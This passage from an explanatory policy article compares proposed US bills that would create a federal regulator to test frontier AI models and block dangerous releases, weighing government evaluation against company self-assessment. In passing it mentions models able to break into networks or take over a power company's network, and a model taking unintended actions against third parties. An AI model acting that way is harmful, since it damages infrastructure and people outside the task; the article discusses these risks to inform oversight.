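ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has the same limit. A certificate can reassure customers about how a developer handles their data, but it provides no evidence of whether the developer's model could take over a power company's network.

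### Moving the decision to a regulator

Three major proposals from members of the US Congress would take part of this judgement away from developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

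| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main condition for release | The model meets safety standards set by the government | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standard |

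The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. A company whose model breaks into a network in three of ten attempts could check that result against a government standard, and the Commerce Secretary could block the model's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators would also test models before internal use, a stage at which SB 53 only requires developers to describe their own reviews. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could cover a case like the one involving Hugging Face.

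The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that works on AI testing, require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits could help against a danger that no threshold covers, but CAISI would first have to decide how to measure growth.

The FRONTIER Act has changed, and its July version would have given a new Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for company frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensed outside organisations would have judged whether a framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the bill. SB 53 has no such check on adequacy.

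An earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte specified most directly who would define acceptable risk. CAISI would have done so together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

Supporters of federal rules argue that companies should not judge their own products. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, emphasised clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

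A common rule would also remove one reason companies give for not stopping unless others do. If every American developer had to meet the same standard, a cautious one would lose less by waiting. A regulator that saw every company's results could also consider the combined risk from all of them, which no single developer can do.

The strongest practical objection is that the government may not be able to test models adequately before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reviewed an OpenAI proposal for federal pre-release checks and concluded that they would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questioned OpenAI's plan to rely on a new industry of private assessors. It suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about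 five frontier developers. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two, provided that Congress pays for the evaluators.

A regulator would also have to choose a limit using harm estimates that can vary 200-fold, and a mistake would affect every developer at once. If the limit were too low, defenders might wait months for a model that could have repaired their software. A limit that was too high could let companies cite government approval for a release that a more cautious developer would have delayed. These are good reasons to review the limit often and publish the evidence for it, but not to let companies set it, since they face the same uncertainty and also have a product to sell.

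Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, acting without a new law, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An administration can impose such a demand much sooner than Congress can pass a statute, but it can also drop it more easily than Congress can repeal one. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. By then, if Epoch AI's estimate still held, anyone could download a model that could hack as well as the best closed models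 could about a year after the law passed.
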